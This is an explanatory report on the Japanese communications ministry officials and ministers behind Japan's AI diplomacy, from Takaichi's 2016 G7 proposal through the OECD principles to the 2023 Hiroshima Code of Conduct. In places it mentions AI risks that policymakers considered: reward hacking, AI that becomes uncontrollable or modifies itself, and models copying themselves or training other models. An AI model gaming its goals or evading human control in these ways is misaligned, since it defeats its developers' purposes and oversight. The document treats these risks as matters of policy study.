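# The officials and ministers of Japan's communications ministry who led its AI diplomacy

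## Who are these officials, and why does a communications ministry speak for Japan on AI?

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) regulates telephone networks, radio spectrum and broadcasting, and oversees local government, elections and the postal system. Since 2016 it has also led much of Japan's international work on rules for artificial intelligence. That year its minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 group of large advanced democracies begin discussing common principles for AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted such principles, and the G20, a wider group of large economies, followed. In 2023 MIC chaired the Hiroshima AI Process talks, in which the G7 produced a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems.

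Politicians and career officials split this work. The minister makes the proposal, chairs the meeting that the press attends and announces the result, but often leaves the post within a year. Career officials draft the text, negotiate it with their counterparts from other governments, and usually stay on when the minister changes. Yoichi Iida did this most often for Japan on AI, chairing the negotiations among officials in 2016, 2019 and 2023.

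Nearly everything they negotiated is soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and codes that carry no legal penalty. A company does not break the law by ignoring the Code of Conduct, for example. Governments can agree on such texts in months, without a treaty or a vote in parliament, but the texts' effect depends on how far governments and companies choose to follow them.

### How AI reached the telecommunications officials

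MIC dates from January 2001, when Japan merged its Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications with the home affairs ministry and a central management agency. (KidzSearch's encyclopedia entry *Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications* dates the minister's post to 6 January 2001; Iida's own profiles put the merger in 2000.) The telecommunications side of the new ministry continued the posts ministry's international work. This is probably the main reason MIC speaks on AI today, because the forums that first took up AI were ones that communications officials already attended.

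The OECD is the clearest case. Its digital committee, formerly the Committee on Digital Economy Policy and now the Digital Policy Committee, brings together officials from member governments. Iida described its history in a 2022 interview for *Inside the OECD - Committees and their Chairs*, a book from Poland's foreign ministry. In the early 1990s, the OECD staff who did this work sat in a division for "Information, Computer and Communication Policy". By 2022 the committee's mandate covered AI, 5G and big data. In the G7, AI was also added to a telecommunications agenda. The 2016 meeting at which Takaichi raised AI was for ministers of information and communications technology. The officials preparing it spent part of their time on the free flow of information across borders, according to *Yoichi Iida*, a profile on the Global Partnership on AI's website.

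MIC has never had the subject to itself, though. Four other parts of the government hold pieces of it:

- The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, is responsible for the national AI plan of December 2025. The plan falls under an AI law that parliament passed in May 2025.
- The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wrote Japan's AI guidelines for business jointly with MIC.
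- The Digital Agency works on data crossing borders. In June 2025 its minister, Masaaki Taira, urged the OECD to strengthen its committees on data governance, as the Digital Agency reported.
- The foreign ministry manages relations with the OECD as a whole. MOFA's *Japan and OECD* (2026) includes an AI workshop for Southeast Asian countries among its events of September 2026.

Japan's delegations show how its ministries' roles overlap. When Japan chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in 2024, the OECD listed Prime Minister Fumio Kishida with the ministers for communications, foreign affairs, digital transformation and economic policy, and the head of the economy ministry. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* recorded three Japanese politicians, from the Digital Agency, MIC and METI, meeting one European commissioner at talks in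 2026.

In the foreword to its 2026 white paper, MIC (2026) claimed to have led AI governance at home and abroad. The claim is easier to defend for its work abroad. MIC's *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026), a progress report for its study group on AI governance, treats the Hiroshima AI Process as the ministry's own work but credits the national plan to the Cabinet Office. At home, MIC is one of several ministries involved in AI governance, and its share may be shrinking. Takaichi, by then prime minister, reshuffled the cabinet on 17 September 2026. According to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office (2026), *高市内閣総理大臣記者会見*, she gave AI strategy to the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, and the spread of AI through the economy to METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa. Hisayuki Fujii, the new minister at MIC, received extra duties in regional development and in planning a secondary capital.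 In her opening remarks, Takaichi assigned no AI duties to his post and did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

### What a chair can and cannot do

Much of the influence that people attribute to MIC comes from holding the chair, so it helps to know what the job allows.

The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its members take turns holding the year-long presidency, and the country holding it hosts the meetings and sets the agenda. Japan held it twice in this period, in 2016 and 2023. Most of the negotiating happens in working groups, where officials from each government go through a draft line by line before ministers meet to adopt it. An official from the presiding country chairs each group. The chair normally circulates the first draft, decides which disputes to take up and in what order, suggests compromise wording, and judges when a text is ready for ministers.

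These are advantages because everyone else is amending a document that the chair's team wrote. But the governments don't vote on the text, so the chair has to change or remove any sentence that even one of them refuses.

The G20 works in the same way, and its 2025 meetings in South Africa show the limits of what a chair can do. The digital economy ministers met in Cape Town on 29 September, and the ministers of an AI task force met the following day. Iida (2025), in *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*, a set of slides on digital governance for a study meeting in Japan, recorded that the United States and others opposed a ministerial declaration. South Africa instead issued chair's statements, which a chair can publish without the other governments' agreement but which don't commit those governments to anything.

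An OECD committee chair is elected and can hold the position for years, but its powers are limited. The digital committee is one of more than 300 committees and expert groups, and the OECD's Council of ambassadors, which sits above them, decides by consensus. Only the Council can adopt formal OECD recommendations, such as the 2019 AI principles. The Secretariat, which has more than 3,500 employees by the OECD's count, does most of the drafting. As is usual, the OECD (2025) credited its Secretariat with preparing a November 2025 paper and two committees, the digital one and another on industry, with approving it. The credits do not name the chair. A chair can press for certain priorities, run the discussion and look for wording that the members will accept. This can help keep a subject on the agenda for several years, but the chair cannot impose a national policy on the other members.

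### Yoichi Iida

Iida studied economics at the University of Tokyo and joined the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications in 1988. *Yoichi Iida*, Asia Tech x Singapore's speaker profile for a May 2025 conference, gives the fullest account of his career after that. The ministry sent him to the OECD Secretariat from 1991 to 1993, where he worked in the communications division that served the committee he later chaired. From 1998 to 2001 he was at the Japanese embassy in Germany. He returned to Tokyo that year, when the new ministry began work, and stayed in international affairs.

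Yoichi Iida ran the G7 working group on information and communications technology in 2016. In 2019 he ran the G20's Digital Economy Task Force, which prepared the wording on AI and data for that year's ministers and leaders. On 21 November 2019, at a session in Paris, the members of the OECD digital committee elected him as their chair for 2020. MIC's press notice of the vote, *Yoichi Iida, Director of International Research and Policy Coordination* (2019), gives his rank at the time in its title. He later became deputy director-general for G7 and G20 relations. He also co-chaired the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, a body of governments and experts that began in 2020 and has since partnered with the OECD. In 2023 he chaired two G7 groups, the standing group on digital policy and a new one for the Hiroshima AI Process.

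In the 2022 interview Iida called the OECD chair a "dream come true" and traced the wish back to his posting in the early 1990s. He said the job fitted with his work at the G7 and G20, which have few analysts of their own and get most of their analysis of digital policy from the OECD. Someone who chairs in all three can ask for a study in one and use it in another. Iida credited OECD colleagues with "tremendous support and guidance" during the 2016 and 2019 negotiations.

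MIC later gave him the title of special negotiator. By May 2025 he was special policy adviser to the minister, and the title page of his November 2025 slides lists three positions: adviser (*san'yo*) to MIC, chair of the OECD Digital Policy Committee, and chair of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, the voluntary group of countries that support the process. It is unclear whether he still held all three in late 2026. He kept the international chairs when he moved from running part of the ministry to advising it, which suggests that by then they depended more on him personally than on his post in the ministry.

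The accounts from MIC, the Global Partnership on AI and the Singapore conference agree on posts and dates wherever they overlap. Claims of credit, such as "leading the discussion", warrant caution because biographies of this sort usually come from the speaker or the speaker's office.

A different Yoichi Iida, an engineering graduate of the same university with 33 years at METI, became Japan's National Cyber Director on 1 July 2025, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Mr Iida Yoichi*.

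### The other officials

Takuo Imagawa is the most senior of the career officials who have recently spoken for MIC abroad. According to MWC Barcelona's *Takuo Imagawa*, he joined the posts ministry in 1990, two years after Iida, and ran the Telecommunications Bureau before becoming Vice-Minister for International Affairs. Despite the title, this is a civil servant's post; the politicians below a Japanese minister are the state ministers and parliamentary vice-ministers. Imagawa accompanied Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba to the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. NICT (2026), a national research institute for communications technology, reported that he met Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, in July 2026 and described Japan's approach to AI governance, including the Hiroshima AI Process.

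Hiroshi Yoshida and Yukio Teramura, also senior officials, have represented the ministry abroad too.

### The ministers

Six ministers matter to this story. Takaichi and Takeaki Matsumoto each held the post twice.

| Minister | In office at MIC | Connection with the AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Sanae Takaichi | 3 September 2014 – 3 August 2017; 11 September 2019 – 16 September 2020 | Made the 2016 proposal to the G7 |
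| Takeaki Matsumoto | 21 November 2022 – 13 September 2023; 14 December 2023 – 1 October 2024 | In office when the Hiroshima AI Process began, and again when the Friends Group started in May 2024 |
| Junji Suzuki | 13 September 2023 – 14 December 2023 | In office when the G7 published the Code of Conduct |
| Seiichiro Murakami | 1 October 2024 – 21 October 2025 | In office for the first meeting in person of the Friends Group, February 2025 |
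| Yoshimasa Hayashi | 21 October 2025 – 17 September 2026 | In office for the second such meeting, March 2026 |
| Hisayuki Fujii | Since 17 September 2026 | Current minister |

Between January 2020, when Iida took up the OECD chair, and November 2025, when he still held it, eight different people served as minister. Some of them barely had time to learn the subject. Suzuki had three months, which happened to include the publication of the Code of Conduct, and then Matsumoto came back. (The digital minister at the 2026 talks with the European Union, Hisashi Matsumoto, is a different politician.)

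Even a minister who stays only a short time can commit the government in public, and other governments notice the rank of the person asking. Hayashi had already been foreign minister and chief cabinet secretary, the government's main spokesman, when he came to MIC. At the March 2026 meeting, Hayashi himself appealed to the Friends Group, which by then had 66 countries and regions by MIC's count (2026), to work together on safe and trustworthy AI. Iida chaired the group, according to his slides from four months earlier.

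Takaichi is the only one of the six who went on to lead the government. She became prime minister on 21 October 2025 and formed another cabinet on 18 February 2026, with Hayashi still at MIC, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Ministers*. She seems to have got on well with the ministry's staff. Japanese officials brief their minister, often very early in the morning, on how to answer questions in parliament. Takaichi ended those briefings at MIC, according to Adnkronos' *Profiles of Ministers in Japan's Takaichi Cabinet I* (2025), a piece from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, and she still had many supporters in the ministry when she became prime minister.

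## What did Sanae Takaichi propose in 2016, and what came of it?

Takaichi raised AI with the G7 on 29 April 2016, at a two-day meeting of information and communications technology (ICT) ministers that she was chairing in Takamatsu. Iida chaired the working group of officials. MIC circulated a single page with eight principles for AI developers, and Takaichi asked the other governments to begin discussing an international guideline along those lines. They agreed to the discussion but did not adopt the principles. In 2019, the OECD and the G20 adopted lists that overlap a good deal with the eight principles.

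AI took up a small part of the meeting. At the closing press conference, most of the visitors talked about the G7's ICT ministers meeting for the first time in 21 years, moving data across borders, and a target of bringing 1.5 billion more people online by 2020. In MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi is the only head of delegation who mentions AI before a reporter asks about it.

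### The study behind the proposal

The principles came from a study group on the "networking of AI" that MIC's policy research institute convened in February 2016, according to *Issues of Security and Ethical Responsibility that Accompany the Development of AI* (Shiba, 2016), a commentary from the Institute for International Monetary Affairs. Interest in AI was high that spring. Google's AlphaGo program had just beaten a grandmaster at the board game Go, and The Japan Times reported that the government would show the G7 an estimate that AI could bring Japan around ¥121 trillion by 2045.

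The group treated AI as a component of communications networks, which suited a communications ministry. Its members reasoned that nearly all AI can be connected to a network, even if it isn't now. MIC's officials later added that a connected system can spread its effects across borders, so countries need to share precautions. The officials set out both arguments in MIC's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について* (2017), a paper for the ministry's expert advisers.

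Before the Takamatsu meeting, the study group finished an interim report recommending that Japan start work on international principles for AI research and development. The group used the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as models. The OECD's privacy guidelines also contain eight principles and end with accountability.

### The eight principles

MIC's handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, has about one line for each principle. Later in 2016 the study group published a fuller report listing the topics each principle should cover. The table shows the two side by side. "The system" here means what MIC called an AI network system, a communications network with AI as one of its parts.

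| Principle | What the handout asked of developers | Topics the study group listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify what the system does | Records of its behaviour; avoiding "black box" algorithms |
| User assistance | Consider how the system can help users and give them suitable choices | Defaults, feedback and other "nudges"; designs that anyone can use |
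| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Emergency stops; limits on its abilities and network access; control of its goals |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Resistance to cyberattacks, disrupted sensors and physical attack |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and others | Risk assessment; keeping built-in hazards to a minimum |
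| Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and others | Robots entering or watching private spaces; personal and brain data |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Building ethics into machines; connecting AI to human brains |
| Accountability | Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Explanation, disclosure and dialogue |

MIC proposed that developers "ensure" transparency, human control and security, but only give "consideration" to safety and privacy. Its handout contained no tests or thresholds, and no explanation of how a developer could show that a system was controllable.

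Japan's first proposal to the G7 therefore included human control, though only in a single line. The study group considered the subject in more detail. It listed the risk that an AI would modify itself and then behave in ways nobody intended, and the risk that many different AIs on one network would interact badly. By December 2016 MIC's officials were also writing about reward hacking, in which an AI achieves its goal as literally specified but defeats the developer's purpose. They suggested that developers first test a system in a closed laboratory if it was likely to become uncontrollable, or if nobody could tell whether it would. They also suggested that, once the system was in use, humans or other trusted AIs should supervise it and be able to stop, disconnect or repair it.

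Some of the ministry's expert advisers saw practical difficulties. Itakura pointed out that an emergency stop could itself cause an accident, so developers would need a procedure for handing control back to people. Kurihara warned that a large group of simple AIs might behave quite differently from any one of them, and suggested testing such systems in enclosed "AI ranches".

### What the ministers agreed

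At the press conference on 30 April, Takaichi said that AI would bring "revolutionary change" to society and the economy. She also said people were predicting that AI would one day match human intelligence. She wanted the G7 to lead an effort with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications, to assess AI's effects and draw up principles for its development, with industry and academia taking part. When a reporter from the broadcaster NHK asked for the meeting's one major outcome, she chose the revival of the meeting itself. She then named AI and cybersecurity as two areas for concrete work by Japan, and promised to report results to the next ministers' meeting, in Italy.

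The clearest foreign support came from Ed Vaizey, the British minister. When a Kyodo News reporter asked him about international rules for AI, he called Japan's approach "very sensible". He said the meeting had helped push AI up the British government's agenda, and that Britain would like to work with Japan on "refining these principles". His response was warmer than politeness required, but it did not commit Britain to anything, and offering to refine the principles did not amount to accepting them.

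The ministers' joint declaration was more reserved. It mentioned AI in only one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics (G7, 2016). The ministers encouraged research on all of these and planned to take account of their "broader societal and economic implications", but they did not mention the eight principles or a guideline for AI developers. This fits what Takaichi told reporters after the first day. According to The Japan Times, she said the other ministers had generally supported her call for further discussion.

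Eight months later, Takaichi made a stronger claim in a New Year greeting in New Breeze (2017), the magazine of the ITU Association of Japan. She wrote that Japan had proposed a set of principles "that were accepted following international discussions" among the participating countries. This may be a loose translation, but as written it is wrong, or at least much stronger than the declaration supports.

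Press reports also made the proposal sound stricter than it was. Two weeks before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that Japan wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". But Yukiko Tsuchiya, an MIC official, called the proposed guidelines a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" in a slide presentation, *Towards AI Network Society* (2018). Those words are not on the 2016 handout, so MIC might have softened its position afterwards. Still, the handout supports her description, because in it MIC asked for a guideline that developers would take into account and did not mention penalties. The Nation's reporter was probably using "rules" loosely, since the article later calls the principles "guidelines".

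### The 2017 draft and its critics

In October 2016, MIC set up an advisory body of experts, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to turn the eight principles into a full text. The group finished its "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" in July 2017, and Takaichi left the ministry a few days later.

The 2017 draft had nine principles. The experts put the new one, collaboration, first. It asked developers to pay attention to whether AI systems could connect and work with one another. MIC's officials had compared the two possible orders, and one reason they gave for starting with collaboration was that anyone quoting the first two or three principles would then mention a benefit as well as risks. The experts' vice-chair, Mitomo, had warned that too much emphasis on risk would leave an unhappy impression.

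The wording also became weaker. In 2016 developers were to ensure human control of AI, but by 2017, according to Tsuchiya's summary, they were to "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". The wording on transparency and security changed in the same way, and developers were to "make efforts" towards accountability. The experts also wrote into the draft's basic philosophy that the guidelines were non-binding soft law and should not put an excessive burden on developers.

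Companies and researchers had pushed for this, in two rounds of public comment and from inside the advisory body. These were the main objections:

- **Certification.** MIC's officials had suggested that an independent body might certify AI that followed the principles, and that people using certified AI might face less legal liability if something went wrong. Critics replied that certification would discourage developers. MIC deleted the item, explaining that it did not want people to think certification would be compulsory.
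- **Human control.** One commenter doubted that anyone could be sure of stopping an AI safely, and wanted a principle about which risks society would accept. MIC answered that developers should do what their technology allowed and be open about the limits.
- **Transparency.** Maruyama, one of the advisers, feared that a high standard would hold back AI development, given how hard it is to see why a deep-learning system reaches its decisions. He proposed "reasonable transparency", and the experts added wording to that effect.
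- **General-purpose AI.** A commenter on the mid-2017 draft argued that AI able to handle any kind of task was far off, and that including it could restrict the freedom of research. In its draft reply, MIC said that the guidelines were mainly about specialised AI but declined to exclude the general kind, because experts disagreed about when it would arrive and the boundary between the two was not clear.
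- **Researchers.** Another commenter wanted an exemption for people doing advanced research. MIC refused, because research and development often run together, but it left out work done in closed laboratories and in secure "sandboxes" cut off from the wider network.

MIC conceded on certification and transparency, the points most likely to cost companies money, but kept its position on scope. Its decision on general-purpose AI looks better now than it did to the critics, because within six years the G7 was negotiating a code for developers of broadly capable AI systems.

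The definition of AI was harder to defend. The 2017 draft defined AI software as software that changes its own output or program during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. Preferred Networks (2018), a Tokyo company that develops AI, criticized this definition in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見*, a submission to a separate government council on AI principles. The company pointed out that the definition covers much ordinary software, such as Japanese typing software that reorders its suggestions based on the user's past choices, and shopping sites that adjust to each customer. It argued that if MIC meant information systems in general, the ministry should write principles for those and stop using the word "AI". By then, MIC had added a sentence to the draft saying that discussion of the definition should continue.

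Some commenters still objected, even though the texts were soft law. When MIC went on to write guidelines for organisations that use AI, Keidanren (2019), Japan's main business federation, responded in *AIガバナンス検討会の検討についての意見*. It accepted that the guidelines were not regulation, but feared that their influence on society could still make companies hesitate to use AI, and asked the ministry to drop the word "guidelines" from the title. Another commenter opposed ad hoc soft law because it made investment unpredictable, and preferred properly designed legislation if the government was going to regulate at all. MIC replied that AI was still in its infancy, that laws could stifle it, and that sharing good practice and non-binding guidance was the better way to build agreement.

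The 2017 text was written for discussion abroad, but it stayed in use longest in Japan. In April 2024 MIC and the economy ministry merged it with two later sets of guidelines to make the AI guidelines for business, according to their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). The overview lists the 2017 text as the AI development guidelines, without the word "draft".

### From Takamatsu to the OECD and the G20

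MIC presents the 2019 principles as the outcome of a process that Takaichi began. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) shows this process as a timeline from the 2016 proposal to the OECD's AI principles of May 2019 and the G20's of June 2019. In between are the G7 meetings in Italy in 2017 and Canada in 2018, and an OECD expert group called AIGO. The dates are correct, but they do not show that one step caused the next.

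MIC was aiming at the OECD from early on. In the December 2016 paper, its officials were already working out which parts of their text would go into an OECD Council recommendation and which into an annex. The other G7 governments also gave Japan some credit. When their ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they described recent national and international events on AI as "building on the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu". They also mentioned MIC's guidelines, but only as an example of work that had helped people exchange views. A month later, the OECD held a two-day conference on AI policy in Paris with MIC. The expert group followed in 2018.

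So MIC has a good claim to have helped start the discussion and move it to the OECD, but a weaker claim to the content of the OECD's principles. The OECD adopted five principles about values, which Iida's slides summarise as benefiting people and the planet; human rights, values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Transparency and accountability match principles on the 2016 handout almost exactly. The OECD combined security and safety, which were separate on the handout. The handout's human dignity and privacy principles fit reasonably well under human rights, but human control and user assistance have no headings of their own in the OECD's list. Fairness and benefit to the planet were not on the handout. The OECD also added five recommendations to governments, on topics such as research, skills and international cooperation,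 whereas MIC had written only for developers.

Even the matching principles may not have come from Japan. Many organisations were writing about AI ethics in 2016, and MIC's officials cited several of them in their December paper, including the White House, a British parliamentary committee, the engineers' association IEEE and the Partnership on AI, a group founded by technology companies. Transparency, safety and accountability were common themes by then. MIC had also borrowed its format, and some of its approach to privacy and security, from the OECD. Showing that the OECD took a particular phrase from the Takamatsu proposal would require the expert group's drafts.

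Takaichi had no formal part in the final stage, because she did not return to the ministry until September 2019. Iida was involved throughout. He was not yet chair of the OECD's digital committee when the OECD Council adopted the principles in May 2019, but he chaired the G20's Digital Economy Task Force during Japan's presidency. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, so his task was mainly to get agreement from governments outside the OECD, including China's, within weeks of the OECD's decision.

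## How did Matsumoto and Iida bring the G7 to an agreement in 2023?

On 7 April 2023 Takeaki Matsumoto, MIC's minister since the previous November, told a news conference that Japan "would like to lead the discussion" of AI and its risks. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he planned to start at the G7 digital ministers' meeting at the end of the month. ChatGPT, the chatbot from the US company OpenAI, had been public for about four months. The data protection authority in Italy, another G7 member, had temporarily banned it a week before the news conference.

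By December the G7 governments had agreed on a Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI and a set of principles for everyone else who works with it. They reached agreement largely by leaving open whether rules on AI should be legally binding, the question that divided them. Matsumoto made the public case and co-chaired the first ministers' meeting, but he left office before the Code came out. Iida chaired the officials' negotiations over the texts throughout.

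### The Takasaki meeting

The ministers met in Takasaki, in Gunma Prefecture, on 29 and 30 April. Matsumoto chaired the meeting with Japan's digital minister, Taro Kono, and economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, according to MIC's 2023 white paper. AI was one of six themes. In a message before the meeting, Matsumoto (2023) described the AI discussion in one sentence, about making different countries' AI governance interoperable and helping companies take part in setting technical standards. He did not mention generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

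The meeting focused on ChatGPT anyway. Every minister talked about AI, and one participant called the discussions "very intense", according to Asia News Network (2023).

The ministers adopted an action plan on interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI", such as risk assessments, audits and technical standards. They promised to encourage the use of international standards, hold a workshop on how their frameworks could fit together, and work with the OECD and others on ways to measure trustworthiness. They set no deadlines, and no government committed to accepting another country's audits or certificates, so the plan brought no immediate benefit to companies operating in several G7 countries.

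They also agreed to hold talks on generative AI, and the Takasaki declaration lists governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as possible topics. Matsumoto told the chairs' press conference that the G7 should speed up its discussions and send a strong message about where it was heading, according to MIC's slides *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023). The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, 'responsible AI'* quotes him telling reporters that the ministers wanted to encourage AI's development and use while "recognizing the need to establish appropriate rules", though he did not say whether those rules should be laws.

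### Binding rules or voluntary ones

Iida explained the disagreement that October, when he moderated a session in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual conference convened by the UN. According to the transcript on Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023), he said the EU was moving towards a legally binding framework, the AI Act, while the United States, Japan and other members were keeping to soft law, at least at that time. His objective, he said, was "to keep this group to share the same policy direction".

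He first tried to bring the Europeans closer to Japan's position by encouraging them to recognise that innovation needs an open environment, which soft law helps provide. His argument was reasonable, because the Europeans themselves said the AI Act would leave most AI systems unregulated and concentrate on high-risk ones, so in practice the two sides were closer than they sounded. But the EU was still debating the Act internally, and its officials presumably could not sign a G7 text that undercut it. Iida said it was "a little bit difficult for us to find a landing point".

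So the negotiators stopped looking for a shared view on binding rules and agreed that the different frameworks should be interoperable and transparent, which would let companies predict what each jurisdiction expected of them. The ministers then wrote in the Takasaki declaration that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". Matsumoto's message before the meeting was already about interoperability, so the officials had probably changed their aim before the ministers arrived.

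This was a useful retreat for Japan. By Iida's account, Japan had sided with the United States on whether the rules should be binding, and its negotiator began by trying to persuade the Europeans. That doesn't quite fit a later Government of Japan article, in which Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, placed Japan in "the middle ground" between those who promote AI and those who lean towards regulation.

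### From the leaders' mandate to the September draft

Generative AI had become a G7 issue too late for the ministers to settle much about it in April. Iida told the Kyoto audience that it "came up all of a sudden" in March or April. On 24 April he was scheduled to speak at the first meeting of a new government team on AI strategy, where the agenda included G7 preparations. The meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to the minutes.

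On 20 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, in which a working group would discuss generative AI by the end of the year in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. They suggested the five topics from the Takasaki declaration, in the same order, so they were largely approving what the digital ministers had prepared. In the passage on the process, they asked only for discussions and did not mention a code of conduct.

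Matsumoto soon announced that officials would hold their first meeting on 30 May (Lincoln Daily News, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*). The working group's members were the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, so Iida was mostly continuing a negotiation with people he already knew. Under the plan in MIC's June slides, the G7 governments would answer a questionnaire, the working group would use the answers to identify the main issues, and the governments would then negotiate a draft for ministers to approve. Iida said the group held "dozens" of online meetings between June and early October.

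The questionnaire responses went into a stocktaking report, the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). OECD staff drafted it in July and August, when Iida was also chairing the organization's digital committee. The governments' shared concerns included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security. This gave the negotiators a common list of problems before they argued over what developers should do about them.

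The ministers met online for an hour on 7 September. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting on Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists Japan as the chair but does not name a minister. Matsumoto was still in office and left six days later.

The ministers' statement contains ten draft principles for developers and a commitment to turn them into a code of conduct. The ministers called such a code one of the most urgent priorities for global society because the technology was improving so quickly. As a compromise on binding rules, they agreed that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture.

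Some of the content of the draft principles probably came from the United States. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta told the Kyoto session that Meta, Microsoft and other companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July, including one to invest in research on solutions to societal challenges. One of the ten draft principles is that developers should prioritise AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges", such as climate change and health.

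### The Kyoto session

Iida moderated the Kyoto session on 8 October, three weeks before the G7 published the Code. He called the session "one of the very first steps" in sharing the G7's ideas with others, but it came late for anyone hoping to change the text.

He asked the panel to concentrate on the benefits of AI. He said governments discussed its risks in order to make use of it, because people would not be comfortable using AI until those risks were addressed. Speakers from Meta, Microsoft and Preferred Networks, the company that had criticised MIC's definition of AI in 2018, then described their products at length.

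The speakers from outside the G7 were more interested in who was making the rules. Amrita Choudhury, from an Indian civil society organisation, agreed with Iida that guidelines would suit developing countries better than restrictions, which could hold back their small companies. She welcomed signs that the Hiroshima talks were opening up, but described the G7 as "an exclusive club of seven countries" at a time when power was shifting elsewhere. Iida replied that the G7 had never tried to be exclusive and was always looking for partners. (Japan had invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine to Takasaki.)

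Luciano Mazza de Andrade, who ran the department for science and technology at Brazil's foreign ministry, pointed out that AI models learn mainly from English-language data and may not reflect conditions in developing countries. He praised Japan's leadership, then advised it to "strengthen the dialogue with other organizations" and avoid "a fragmentation of spaces" in which separate initiatives develop. He suggested building momentum at the United Nations, where every country has a seat.

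Iida answered that avoiding fragmentation and promoting interoperability were "very, very important", and that he expected a lot from Brazil's presidency of the G20 in 2024. He did not respond to the suggestion about the UN. The two men seem to have meant different things by fragmentation. Mazza de Andrade was worried about too many forums, most of them without developing countries, while Iida was worried about incompatible rules. The G7 could work on incompatible rules by itself, but its own process was part of the problem Mazza de Andrade described.

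There were practical reasons to start small. Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank said that consensus was hard enough within the G7 and would be harder beyond it. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said that joint efforts by governments, companies and civil society work best when they have one specific problem to solve. Her example, the Christchurch Call, had a much narrower subject than the Hiroshima working group. It tackled the spread of terrorist videos online after an attacker in New Zealand streamed a shooting.

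The next day, G7 representatives met informally in Kyoto and agreed on a draft of the principles for public comment, according to MIC's slides from December 2023. That left three weeks at most to collect comments and revise the text.

### What the Code asks developers to do

On 30 October the leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles for developers and the Code of Conduct, which expands each principle into a paragraph or more of suggested action. The negotiators had changed the September draft in both directions.

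| Subject | Draft principles, 7 September | Code of Conduct, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | Take safety measures before release | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and use |
| Problems after release | "Endeavor" to find and reduce vulnerabilities | Find and reduce them, along with incidents and patterns of misuse "where appropriate" |
| Sharing information | Work towards sharing it responsibly | Work towards this and towards reporting incidents |
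| Marking AI-generated content | Develop and use watermarks or similar techniques | The same, "where technically feasible" |
| Technical standards | Help develop them and align with them | Help develop them and adopt them "where appropriate" |
| Data | No separate principle | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property |

The first action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on managing risks, is the most detailed. Developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The tests should include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers should also keep traceable records of their datasets and decisions. The G7 listed dangers to look for, including help with making biological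 or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. That last danger is probably the closest the Code comes to the human control principle in Takaichi's 2016 proposal, since none of its actions is specifically about human control.

Under the third action, developers should publish a report with every significant new release. It should describe the system's limits, the evaluations they ran for safety and human rights, and the red-teaming results, clearly enough for customers to act on.

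The sixth action covers security. Developers should protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The G7 suggested storing the weights in a secure environment, limiting who can access them, and watching for threats from the developer's own staff.

Much of this specifies what to examine but is vague about what counts as good enough. For example, testing should ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not define an unreasonable risk or say what a developer should do if a system fails. It also did not set a threshold for which systems are "advanced".

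The negotiators kept the wording somewhat abstract so that people with different views could agree to it, according to the Japanese government's article on the process. An exact test might have conflicted with the EU's law, or committed the United States and Japan to something close to regulation. The Code therefore repeats that jurisdictions may implement the actions in different ways. The negotiators also lacked technical answers to some problems. In Kyoto, Iida gave the lack of transparency and the spread of disinformation as examples.

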